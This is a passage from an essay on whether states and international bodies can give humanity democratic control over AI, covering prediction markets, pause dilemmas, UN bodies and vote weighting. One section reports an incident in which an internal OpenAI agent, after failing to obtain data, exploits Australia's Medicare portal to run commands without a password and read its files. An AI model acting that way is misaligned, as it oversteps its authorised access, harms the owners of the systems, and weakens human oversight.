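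Erman and Furendal think companies can become "agents of democracy", which strengthen democratic values such as transparency and accountability without governing on anyone's behalf. A developer that publishes its failed safety tests, for example, helps voters and legislators decide what to do. The risk is "ethics washing", or claiming to hold these values to win customers' trust.

Erman and Furendal accept that involving companies may produce better results, but they argue that judging governance only by its results treats its goals as already settled. People affected by AI have a claim to help choose those goals, including how much risk to run for faster medical progress, even if they care more about safe AI than about who makes it safe. The argument leaves room for private firms whose authority has a democratic source, such as the AI auditors whose job Illinois's elected legislature defined.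 Even a careful developer lacks that source when it sets the limits on its own training.

### Betting on facts

Prediction markets use prices to pool people's beliefs. A contract might pay $1 if an AI system causes more than $10 billion of damage before 2030, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 6 cents, the market's estimate of the probability is roughly 6 per cent. A trader who thinks the probability is 10 per cent expects to make 4 cents on each contract, and by buying she pushes the price up towards her estimate. This gives people with good information a reason to reveal some of it.

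Prediction markets have a good but not decisive record. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and found the market closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien later argued that polls do at least as well once forecasters account for early leads shrinking. Elections are also frequent and have clear outcomes, whereas a contract on human extinction would be useless because nobody could collect the winnings.

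A pair of prediction markets could help governments decide whether to pause AI development. One would estimate the chance of a major AI accident if governments adopt a pause, and the other the chance if they do not. Bets in each market would be cancelled if its condition was not met. Suppose the prices imply a 4 per cent chance with a pause and a 6 per cent chance without one. The difference of two percentage points can misstate how much the pause reduces risk, because governments are more likely to pause if AI already looks dangerous. Accidents might therefore be more common after a pause even if the pause itself prevented some.

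The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system of government based on prediction markets, called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and markets would predict which policies would raise it. Leaving the choice of values to voters makes sense because traders earn money by correctly predicting what happens, and no later event can show whether reducing risk by two percentage points was worth waiting an extra year for new medicines.

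## Whether national controls add up to human control

Elections, agencies and markets give some people a hold over some AI developers, but voters and regulators have little power beyond their own borders. One reply is that the borders don't matter, because every country has a government and the governments together cover everyone. Call this the additive argument:

1. Every person belongs to a state.
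2. Every state answers to its people.
3. Every state controls the AI that affects its people.
4. Humanity therefore controls AI.

The argument that national controls add up to human control rests on premises that are false for much of humanity, and its conclusion would not follow even if they were all true. If the argument were sound, nobody would need a global demos or any new world institution.

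### Who has a state, and which states answer to their people

The premise that everyone belongs to a state is nearly true. The UN refugee agency reports about 4.4 million stateless people and thinks the real number is considerably higher. Roughly 300 million people live outside their country of birth, and many cannot vote in national elections where they live, though some can still vote in the country they left. These gaps matter a great deal to the people affected, but they are only a few per cent of humanity.

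Most of the world's people cannot rely on an election to remove their government, by either of two estimates. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg, calls a country an electoral democracy if it holds free and fair multiparty elections and protects free speech and association well enough to make those elections meaningful. By its estimate, 28 per cent of the world's people lived in such countries at the end of 2024. That figure depends heavily on how India is classified, because India has about 18 per cent of the world's population. V-Dem classes it as an autocracy that holds elections. The Economist Intelligence Unit counts India as a flawed democracy, and put the share of people living in democracies at 45 per cent in 2024.

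Autocratic governments may respond to public anger. China dropped its strictest Covid controls in December 2022, soon after street protests against them. The protesters may have hastened the change, but they could not have replaced the country's leaders for refusing. Elected governments are also only loosely accountable for AI policy, because few people base their vote on it.

### What Australia could do about the Medicare breach

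Australia is a stable democracy with compulsory voting, capable security agencies and a close alliance with the United States, where OpenAI is based. If any country without a frontier developer controls the AI that affects its people, Australia should. The 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model got into an Australian health database is therefore a good test of the third premise.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get unpublished data from one government institute, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server run its instructions without a password. It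 then read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
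| 11 September | Staff at the agency see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the signals intelligence service and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". But Australia could not respond for 83 days because nobody there knew about the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the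 breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged they could choose whether to notify Australia.

Part of the failure was Australia's own, since its systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and Prime Minister Albanese's office did not learn of it for another eight days. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government had not detected the breach. Australia could improve its monitoring without anyone else's agreement, and doing so would give it more control.

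Once officials knew what had happened, they could close the portal, repair it and complain to Sam Altman. Parliament could question OpenAI's executives. Punishing the company was harder. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that Australia's offence of unauthorised access is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent cannot have criminal intent, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the necessary intention or knowledge, even though the agent's operator neither ordered nor foresaw what it did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary of press reports, says that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

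On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Ministers are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. Liability would depend on whether a company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm, which would largely avoid the problem of intent. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027.

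These laws would give Australia some control. It would hear about breaches sooner, and a company that wanted Australian customers would have a reason to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting. But a rule about products on sale in Australia would not have covered the agent that entered the portal, because it was an internal model. A developer with no office, customers or assets in Australia could also ignore a fine unless a foreign court enforced it. Australian law also cannot control whether a company in California lets its experimental agents use the internet.

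Australia could bargain for more influence. Its cybersecurity agencies want OpenAI and Anthropic to train models there to give the government "access and influence". The companies say copyright law would have to change first, which Australian rights holders oppose. Australia could also use threats. The Greens senator Mehreen Faruqi called for a halt to building data centres until the country had proper AI regulation. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so Australia is unlikely to be the only country in this position. A poorer country with few data centres and a small market would have much less to bargain with.

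### When every state controls its own laboratories

Suppose all three premises held, so that every government answered to its people and had complete power over the developers on its territory. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to pause AI training or race ahead. The table shows how good each result is for each state, with A's number first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
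| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and each gets 2, though each would get 3 if both paused.

Each government controls its laboratories completely, and we can even suppose that every citizen agrees with the payoffs. But A's government can choose only the row of the table and B's only the column, so neither can choose the result. "Human control of AI" can mean that some humans control each laboratory, as they do here, or that humans together decide where AI development goes, which they do not. The additive argument uses the first meaning in its premise and the second in its conclusion.

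A third country, C, has no laboratories. Its government therefore trivially controls every laboratory on its territory, but its people have to live with whatever A and B do. Most countries are in C's position.

A and B can keep a pause going without a treaty if they face the choice repeatedly and care enough about the future. Suppose they choose every year, and each pauses until the other races, then races forever. A government that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it gives each year δ times the weight of the year before, its later losses total δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the first-year gain of 1 when δ is ½ or more.

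Two features of AI make cooperation between rival governments harder. A government that thinks a one-year lead could settle the race permanently will give little weight to the future, because its rival may never get a chance to retaliate. Cheating is also hard to detect. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify what its own agent had done to the Medicare portal, and a government watching a rival's secret training run would have far less information.

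### When majorities of majorities decide

States can avoid the race by voting on a common policy, but the result may still differ from what most people want. Take nine states with nine voters each. Every government votes the way most of its voters want, and a measure passes if most states support it.

| States | Voters in favour | Voters against | Votes cast by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states that approve by 5 to 4 | 25 | 20 | 5 in favour |
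| Four states that reject unanimously | 0 | 36 | 4 against |
| Total | 25 | 56 | Passes by 5 to 4 |

The measure passes with the support of 25 of the 81 voters, or 31 per cent, even though every government follows the majority of its voters and no state has more votes than its population warrants. This happens because majorities are counted twice, first within each state and then among the states. The count discards the 20 opponents in the approving states and ignores how strongly the other four states reject the measure.

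With many large states of equal size, a measure can pass with the support of little more than a quarter of the people, because it needs just over half the voters in just over half the states. Each extra layer roughly halves that share. If voters chose regional councils, regional councils chose national governments, and national governments voted at world level, with nine voters in each region, nine regions in each country and nine countries, then 125 of the 729 voters, or 17 per cent, could prevail.

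These are the worst cases. If opinion were divided the same way everywhere, most states would side with most people. The danger is greatest when opinion differs sharply between countries, as it might on AI. For example, people in five countries that expected cheap new medicines could narrowly favour lifting a pause, while everyone in four countries that expected to lose their main export industries opposed it. Many federations deliberately accept some risk of this kind to stop their largest members from dominating the rest. That can be a good reason for the rule, but a decision that more than two thirds of people oppose is hard to describe as humanity's control over AI.

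### What treaties and representation can add

The best reply to the race example is that states can bind one another. Suppose A and B sign a treaty under which any state that races loses 1.5, perhaps through trade sanctions. A state that races alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get from a mutual pause. If both race, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by pausing while the other races. Each state therefore does better by pausing whatever the other does, and any penalty above 1 has the same effect. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 2.

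The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, gave hesitant governments a reason to join by restricting trade in those gases with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations is now a party. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce because its main subjects would be the United States and China, and no other country could easily impose a large penalty on either. The two would have to penalize each other, and each would do itself some harm in the process.

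A treaty would give both states control over the outcome that neither had before. That control would come from the agreement, its inspectors and its penalties, and was not already present in the two states' separate national controls.

Defenders of the additive argument can also say that citizens are still represented when their government negotiates for them. A German voter helps to elect a parliament, which chooses a government, which negotiates a treaty that the parliament then approves. That voter has less influence than in a direct vote, but few people would say they lose control of their taxes because representatives set the rates. The next government can renegotiate or leave the treaty. Some defenders add that international bodies get legitimacy from the states that create them.

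This defence is largely right for citizens of democracies, but it doesn't extend to people who cannot choose their government. Chinese citizens might welcome a treaty that stopped Chinese developers, but they would have no way to insist on it or end it. Leaving China out would still be worse for everyone, because the least careful developer outside a pause can make it fail.

### Peoples who govern together without becoming one

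A treaty among representative governments may still seem too loose to count as collective control. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis suggested a way for several peoples to share control without merging. In 2003, she argued that the European Union should be a demoicracy (from *demoi*, the plural of demos), as an alternative to both an association of separate states and a federal state with a single European people. She later defined demoicracy as a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one". Its members keep their own identities and recognise one another's rules. They also get some say in one another's affairs, because a decision in one country can harm people in another.

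Australians could claim a say in OpenAI's experiments because those experiments had reached their government's computers, without needing to feel any special solidarity with Californians. A claim based on such effects answers the "no global demos" objection better than a promise that a world people will emerge one day.

One European Union procedure lets national parliaments jointly challenge a proposed law. They have eight weeks to object that the proposal deals with something member states should handle themselves. If the objections amount to a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may then go ahead. Parliaments have reached that threshold three times, and the Commission withdrew one of the three proposals.

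Critics say that demoicracy is a flattering name for the EU's democratic deficit, the gap between the power the Union has over people and their say in it. This criticism is too sweeping for Europe, where voters elect both the national governments and the European Parliament, but it is much stronger against a worldwide version. The EU admits only democracies. A global demoicracy that did the same would exclude China and so could not pause AI. If it admitted every state, many of the "peoples" in it would in practice be represented by rulers they had not chosen.

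Some versions also let each people decide whether to join and when to leave. This protects well against domination, but it brings back the problem of secession from a world state. Members could reduce the danger by requiring long notice before a withdrawal and continued inspections after it, but they would have to agree to those terms before joining.

The members of a demoicracy need a common procedure for making joint decisions and the ability to act on them, even if they never become a single people or share an identity. They therefore need some of the capacity of a group agent.

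National controls would therefore add up to human control only if several conditions all held. Governments would have to answer to their peoples, and every state with a frontier developer would have to take part in a common procedure. A state would have to lose more than it could gain by breaking the procedure's decisions. Countries without laboratories, such as C, would need votes, since otherwise the states with laboratories would decide for them. The procedure would also have to take account of both how many people and how many states supported a measure, and let its members reopen decisions.

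An agreement to bind the states with frontier AI developers might need only a few governments, and they could reach it within a few years if they wanted to. Making every government accountable to its people is much further away, because more than half of humanity cannot vote its government out. An effective worldwide pause could therefore come long before human control. Until then, the pause would have the people's consent in some countries and only the rulers' consent in others.

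## International bodies and the global democratic deficit

The United Nations comes closest to giving every state a common procedure, but membership gives most states little power. All members vote in the General Assembly, which can do little more than recommend. The Security Council can give orders, but it has only 15 members, and each of the five permanent members can veto any order. States that want binding rules on a new subject therefore usually negotiate a treaty, which binds only those that join. None of these routes could impose a worldwide pause on AI training against the wishes of the United States or China.

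### What UN bodies and treaties can decide

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Most decisions need a majority of the states voting yes or no, and important questions, including peace and security, need two thirds. The Assembly controls the UN's affairs, such as its budget, but its resolutions on other matters are recommendations. Between 1992 and 2025, it called on the United States more than 30 times to end its embargo on Cuba, usually with only a few states opposed, and the embargo continued. If the Assembly voted for a one-year pause in training advanced AI, developers could lawfully continue.

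The Security Council has five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two years. A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Although few states sit on the Council, every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. If it finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. It has interpreted such threats broadly, and in 2014 it counted the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as one. In 2004, it passed Resolution 1540, which required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands.

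On those precedents, the Council could declare frontier training a threat to peace and order all governments to stop it for a year. No other body could do this to states that objected, but either the United States or China could veto the order. A ban with no end date would last until the Council voted to lift it, and a single permanent member could veto that too. A one-year pause would avoid this problem.

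A treaty conference can write new rules. Delegates normally adopt the text by consensus or by a two-thirds vote, but a state is bound only if it ratifies the treaty, which in the United States usually requires two thirds of the Senate. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. A pause treaty could likewise come into force without the United States and China, and would then stop almost no frontier training. Negotiators could instead require key states to ratify the treaty before it comes into force, but the treaty banning nuclear tests, which needs ratification by 44 named states, was still not in force 30 years after the General Assembly adopted it.

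| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs | Whom it binds | What it could do about the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 states | A majority, or two thirds on important questions | Nobody, outside the UN's own affairs | Recommend it |
| Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | All UN members | Order it, if no permanent member objects |
| Treaty conference | The states that attend | Usually consensus or two thirds | States that ratify | Agree it among those states |

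Members can also leave a treaty. In 2003, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Under a similar clause, a state that gave notice on the first day of a one-year pause in AI training could resume training after three months.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments once considered giving an international authority far more power over a dangerous technology. In January 1946, five months after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. In June, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making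 bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch also insisted that no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss how to control the technology. At the end of the year, the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the talks had stalled by the time the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

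Much of the disagreement was about the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its weapons programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether others were secretly building bombs. The Soviet Union also expected American allies to outvote it in the new authority, so giving up the veto meant accepting decisions it could not influence. Stalin may have been unwilling to abandon the bomb on any terms, in which case a better design would not have saved the plan.

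A pause on AI would be easier to arrange in one way, because American and Chinese developers could stop on the same day without destroying anything. But each government would want inspectors in the other's data centres before its own developers stopped, and might fear that the other's inspectors would take technical secrets. The authority would also face Baruch's difficulty with the veto. Either the two leading states could block a finding that they had cheated, which would make the pause depend on their goodwill, or both would have to submit to judges they did not control.

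### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

The UN's existing bodies for AI are much more modest. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The UN Innovation Network's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and leaves policy to governments.

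An earlier UN advisory body recommended the panel. It also found that 118 member states, mostly poorer ones, took no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). The new bodies include those states to some extent. AP (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN agencies and offices reviewed them. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

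The General Assembly voted on the appointments on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. It approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records the American complaint that the panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach". The American delegate also said that her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel writes reports and has no authority over any developer, though her concern would be reasonable if the UN were creating a regulator.

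Panel members serve for three years and represent neither their governments nor their employers, Guterres said at their first meeting (United Nations, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). This independence makes their findings more credible, but it also means no public can instruct or replace them, which matters little as long as they only advise.

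The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to act on, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Governments that wait for certainty before deciding on a pause are therefore, in effect, deciding against one. The panel could become a respected judge of whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, which is one of the conditions the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets for lifting its proposed ban. But the panel has no power to impose or end such a ban.

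The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel's report gave delegates what Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, calls a shared scientific starting point. Governments can compare policies at the Dialogue and the chairs can summarise the discussion, but it cannot adopt binding rules. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the panel is preparing its next annual report for it.

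By November, governments were divided even over how to support these bodies. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports that Russia proposed a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The European Union and the United States objected, although European governments had voted for the panel's members in February. The Europeans may have disliked the text or its sponsor more than the idea of a UN role.

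The Security Council has the power that these bodies lack, but so far it has mainly heard briefings, which don't oblige its members to act. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and on 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The two executives could put their case to governments able to bind every developer, while 178 countries had no vote on the Council.

Small states can still benefit from taking part in international bodies, where they can raise problems that the leading states have overlooked or learn enough to write better laws at home. But Paraguay's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as America's only because neither vote can stop a training run. For the same reason, China risks little by supporting UN-centred rules. It might care much more about who votes if a vote could close a laboratory in Shanghai.

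### Four institutions that governments could create

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four models for bodies that could do more:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess the technology's opportunities and risks. It could publish findings but not enforce them.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set international safety standards and help governments apply them. It might also monitor compliance.
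- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, especially in countries that would otherwise miss the benefits.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models that they need for safety research.

The UN panel already does much of the commission's work, and Bengio helped write the 2023 proposal. A commission's work is difficult because research on the most advanced systems is young and partly secret. Climate scientists can assess decades of published measurements, but AI experts may depend on what a few companies choose to disclose.

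Only the governance organisation comes close to answering the pause question. Its standards could include a limit on training, and its inspectors could look for violations. Governments would still have to punish offenders, perhaps by refusing them chips or customers. Similarly, in civil aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail to enforce them. Such restrictions give small countries a strong reason to comply, but would put less pressure on the United States itself.

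The other two models would help people without deciding how fast AI develops. A collaborative could bring medical AI to a country that cannot afford it, though Ho and colleagues warn that it might also spread dangerous capabilities. A safety project could make a year's pause more useful by giving researchers work to do during it. But the project would need companies to share their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the developers that most need them.

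### Whether an international organisation can be democratic

An international body's democratic deficit grows with its power. The UN panel has almost no power over anyone, so it hardly matters that nobody elected it. A governance organisation that could shut down a data centre would affect workers, investors and patients around the world, who would have a strong claim to a say in its decisions.

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the American political theorist Robert Dahl concluded that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably cannot become one. Citizens of democracies already find it very hard to control their own government's foreign policy, and Dahl saw no reason to expect that they would have more control over decisions they shared with citizens of many other countries. Each person also has less influence in a larger body, which has to reconcile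 more varied interests. In national elections, parties and candidates argue in public for rival policies, but nothing comparable exists between countries. Dahl described international organisations as places where officials bargain, and thought people should consider the harm to democracy before giving these organisations power.

A Brazilian voter who thought an international AI authority's limit on training was too strict would have to persuade her own government to care, and that government would then have to persuade dozens of others. If the limit stayed, she could not tell whether her president had argued against it or had traded Brazil's vote for a concession on beef exports.

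In *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, Moravcsik (2004) replies that critics compare international organisations with an ideal that no country achieves. Voters everywhere are busy and know little about most policies. Real democracies therefore leave many decisions to courts, central banks and regulators, partly because they have expertise and partly because they can resist powerful minorities. If citizens accept that arrangement at home, Moravcsik argues, they have no general reason to reject it abroad.

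Moravcsik tests this view on the European Union. At the time, the Union's revenue was capped at about 1.3 per cent of Europe's economic output, and it employed fewer people than a modest city. Everyday laws needed between 70 and 100 per cent of the governments' weighted votes, more than any country required for its own laws. EU officials had the most independence in fields such as central banking, where national governments also protect officials from elections. The Union was not mainly responsible for any of the five issues that mattered most to voters in most of western Europe, which included health care and taxation. However, Moravcsik criticises the European Central Bank, which was more independent than any national bank he knew of.

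His defence works well for Europe, but he doubts that it extends to most other international organisations. The defence relies on member governments being influential, competent and democratic, and many are not. An AI authority would need China as a member, so at least one of its two most important members would not meet these conditions.

Koenig-Archibugi (2018), in *International organizations and democracy*, suggests a different comparison, between an international organisation and what would happen without it. Without an AI authority, the executives of a few companies decide how fast to train AI, subject to whatever laws their governments pass. Even a poorly accountable authority could give Australians or Nigerians more say than they have now. But it could also do harm if it discouraged their governments from passing their own laws.

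### Whether international rules can improve democracy at home

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik went further in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), arguing that joining an international organisation can make a country more democratic. They define democracy as the people's ability to govern themselves over the long run, after due reflection. This requires elections, but also protection for minorities, well-informed debate and limits on factions, by which they mean groups whose interests conflict with the public's.

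Trade is their main example of controlling factions. A tariff on steel helps a few steelmakers a great deal and costs each consumer a little, so the steelmakers lobby harder. If other countries will cut their tariffs in return, exporters have a reason to oppose the steelmakers, and the wider public benefits. On rights, they cite the European Court of Human Rights, which had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960 and ruled for the complainant in 80 per cent of them. On debate, they cite the UN's climate panel, whose reports gave all governments a common body of evidence.

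Keohane and colleagues acknowledge that international bodies do not always help democracy. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council required states to freeze the assets of people listed as suspected supporters of terrorism. Officials compiled the list in private, and those on it had no hearing. About 450 people and institutions in Europe lost access to their money. Keohane and colleagues conclude that the Council was spreading antidemocratic practices.

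Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, think this account gives too little weight to representation. They argue that a policy can be good for people without being democratic, because a government is democratic by virtue of representing them. Better debate or cheaper imports therefore cannot simply make up for a loss of representation. Countries could also often achieve the same benefits through their own reforms.

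Gartzke and Naoi worry more about factions than the original article did. They argue that groups that have captured a national government will try to capture an international body too, and that voters cannot remove its officials. They cite research on governments using foreign aid to buy votes at the United Nations and the International Whaling Commission. They also argue that powerful states create international organisations for their own benefit, and that when these states let the organisations influence domestic politics, they intend the effects to fall mostly on weaker countries.

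Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik reply in *Constitutional Democracy and World Politics* (2011) that their critics have confused representation with direct participation. A system that lets fewer people take part in each decision may represent the public better if it keeps a lobby from dominating. But they accept that international bodies create winners and losers and so attract lobbying too. They call this the critics' most important point, and ask researchers to find out when such bodies are easier to capture than national governments. The disagreement is therefore partly about what democracy means and partly about this factual question, which nobody had answered.

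### What carries over to AI

The argument about factions fits AI well. Frontier developers are few and rich, and some of their owners and executives spend heavily on elections, while everyone bears the risks. National politicians who want to restrain these developers also face the objection that foreign rivals will race ahead. An international agreement would address that objection, as reciprocal tariff cuts addressed the steelmakers' objection. Each country would restrict its own developers in return for restrictions on foreign ones. Voters who want safer AI could then support a policy that doesn't leave their country behind.

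But an AI authority would be an attractive target for capture. Like national regulators, it would depend on experts with ties to the developers. The leading states could offer cheap chips or access to their best models in return for votes, much as governments have done with aid. Spreading power among several bodies or dividing votes differently might make capture harder.

The comparison with trade also fails when a country objects to a rule. Keohane and colleagues defend world trade law partly because it leaves members room to refuse. Europeans can keep out genetically modified food without proof that it is dangerous, so long as they compensate the exporters. A pause could not work this way, because a state that paid compensation and kept training might defeat the purpose of the pause. Keohane and colleagues are also reassured that international organisations are weak and cannot easily override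 a large state. But an authority too weak to threaten national democracy because it could not stop a training run would be useless for a pause.

Moravcsik's comparison with courts and central banks supports much the same division of work as Majone's account of national agencies. An international body could check whether a data centre had stopped training, but the case for letting its officials decide whether to pause is much weaker, because the public would care a great deal about a worldwide halt to AI. The European Union that Moravcsik defended mostly handled matters that voters cared little about, and he and his co-authors expect publics to keep closer control of the issues they care about most.

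Setting the technical rules would also mean deciding who is subject to them. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and a year later developers can build an equally capable model with half as many. The authority would have to lower the limit to keep the same protection, and some universities and smaller companies might then need its permission for the first time. National legislatures could keep some control if the treaty let the authority lower the limit only temporarily, until they had voted on the change.

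Inspection would give the authority power over individuals as well as states. Its staff might search a company's records or accuse a researcher of running a secret project. The Security Council's al-Qaida list shows the danger of giving the accused no right to respond. In 2009, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. An AI authority could offer an independent hearing from the start, although it might have to halt a suspect training run during the hearing.

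Dahl's objection is strongest when people cannot undo a decision. Voters can seek to change an ordinary law at the next election, but a permanent AI authority might outlast several governments, and a country that left it could face sanctions. Having no authority could also have irreversible results, because a developer may be unable to recall a dangerous model. A pause in AI development that expired after a year unless national parliaments renewed it would limit the risk that voters could not undo the decision. However, a single parliament could then restart the race to build advanced AI by voting no, unless the treaty let a large enough majority of parliaments renew the pause for every country.

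## How seats and votes could be shared out in world-level decisions

An AI authority able to stop training runs would need a rule for weighting its members' votes. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, while voting by population gives each person equal weight. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to countries that contribute more money, and a few organisations give more votes to countries with more at stake. The same governments, voting the same way, could therefore approve a one-year pause under one rule and reject it under another.

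### Equal states or equal persons

Giving each state one vote protects small countries from large ones, and it suits a legal order in which no state has authority over another. It also lets governments that represent few people outvote governments that represent many. The world has about 8.3 billion people in 2026, according to INED's *All countries*, which uses UN projections. A two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members is 129 states. The 129 smallest, from Tuvalu (9,400 people) to Somalia (20 million), have 727 million people, or 8.8 per cent of humanity, according to Worldometer's *Population by country*. If each of their governments followed a bare majority at home, the support of 4.4 per cent of humanity would be enough to pass a decision. Blocking a two-thirds majority takes 65 states, and the 65 smallest have 0.9 per cent of the world's people.

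A majority made up of small states is unlikely, because states such as Singapore, Cuba and Israel have little reason to vote as a bloc. But when every state has an equal vote, a government looking for support gains as much from winning over Nauru, with 12,000 people, as from winning over Nigeria, with 242 million.

A weakness of voting by population is that seven governments could outvote the other 186 if each government cast all its people's votes together. The seven are India, with 17.8 per cent of the world's people, China, with 17.0 per cent, and the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Together they have 51.1 per cent.

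A world parliament would also have difficulty representing small countries. If it had 800 seats shared out in proportion to population, each member would represent about 10.4 million people, and 100 of the 193 UN members are too small to fill one seat. The European Parliament gives larger countries more seats, but fewer than their populations would earn proportionally. Germany has 96 seats and Malta has six, so a German member represents about 870,000 people and a Maltese member about 92,000. This keeps small countries in the chamber without giving them as many seats as large ones. But countries would have to bargain over how steeply seats should rise with population, unless they had a principle for deciding it.

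### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed sharing out votes among countries so that every person has the same chance of deciding the outcome when each country votes at home and then casts all its votes as one block.

Take a country with an odd number of voters, n, and suppose each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. A voter decides the result only if the others split evenly. With three voters, the other two split in two of four possible cases, so the chance is one half. With nine voters, the other eight split evenly in 70 of 256 cases, or 27 per cent. The general formula is

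(n − 1)! / [((n − 1)/2)!² × 2ⁿ⁻¹],

and Stirling's approximation for factorials turns this into about √(2/(πn)) when n is large. A country with 100 times as many voters therefore gives each of them a tenth of the chance.

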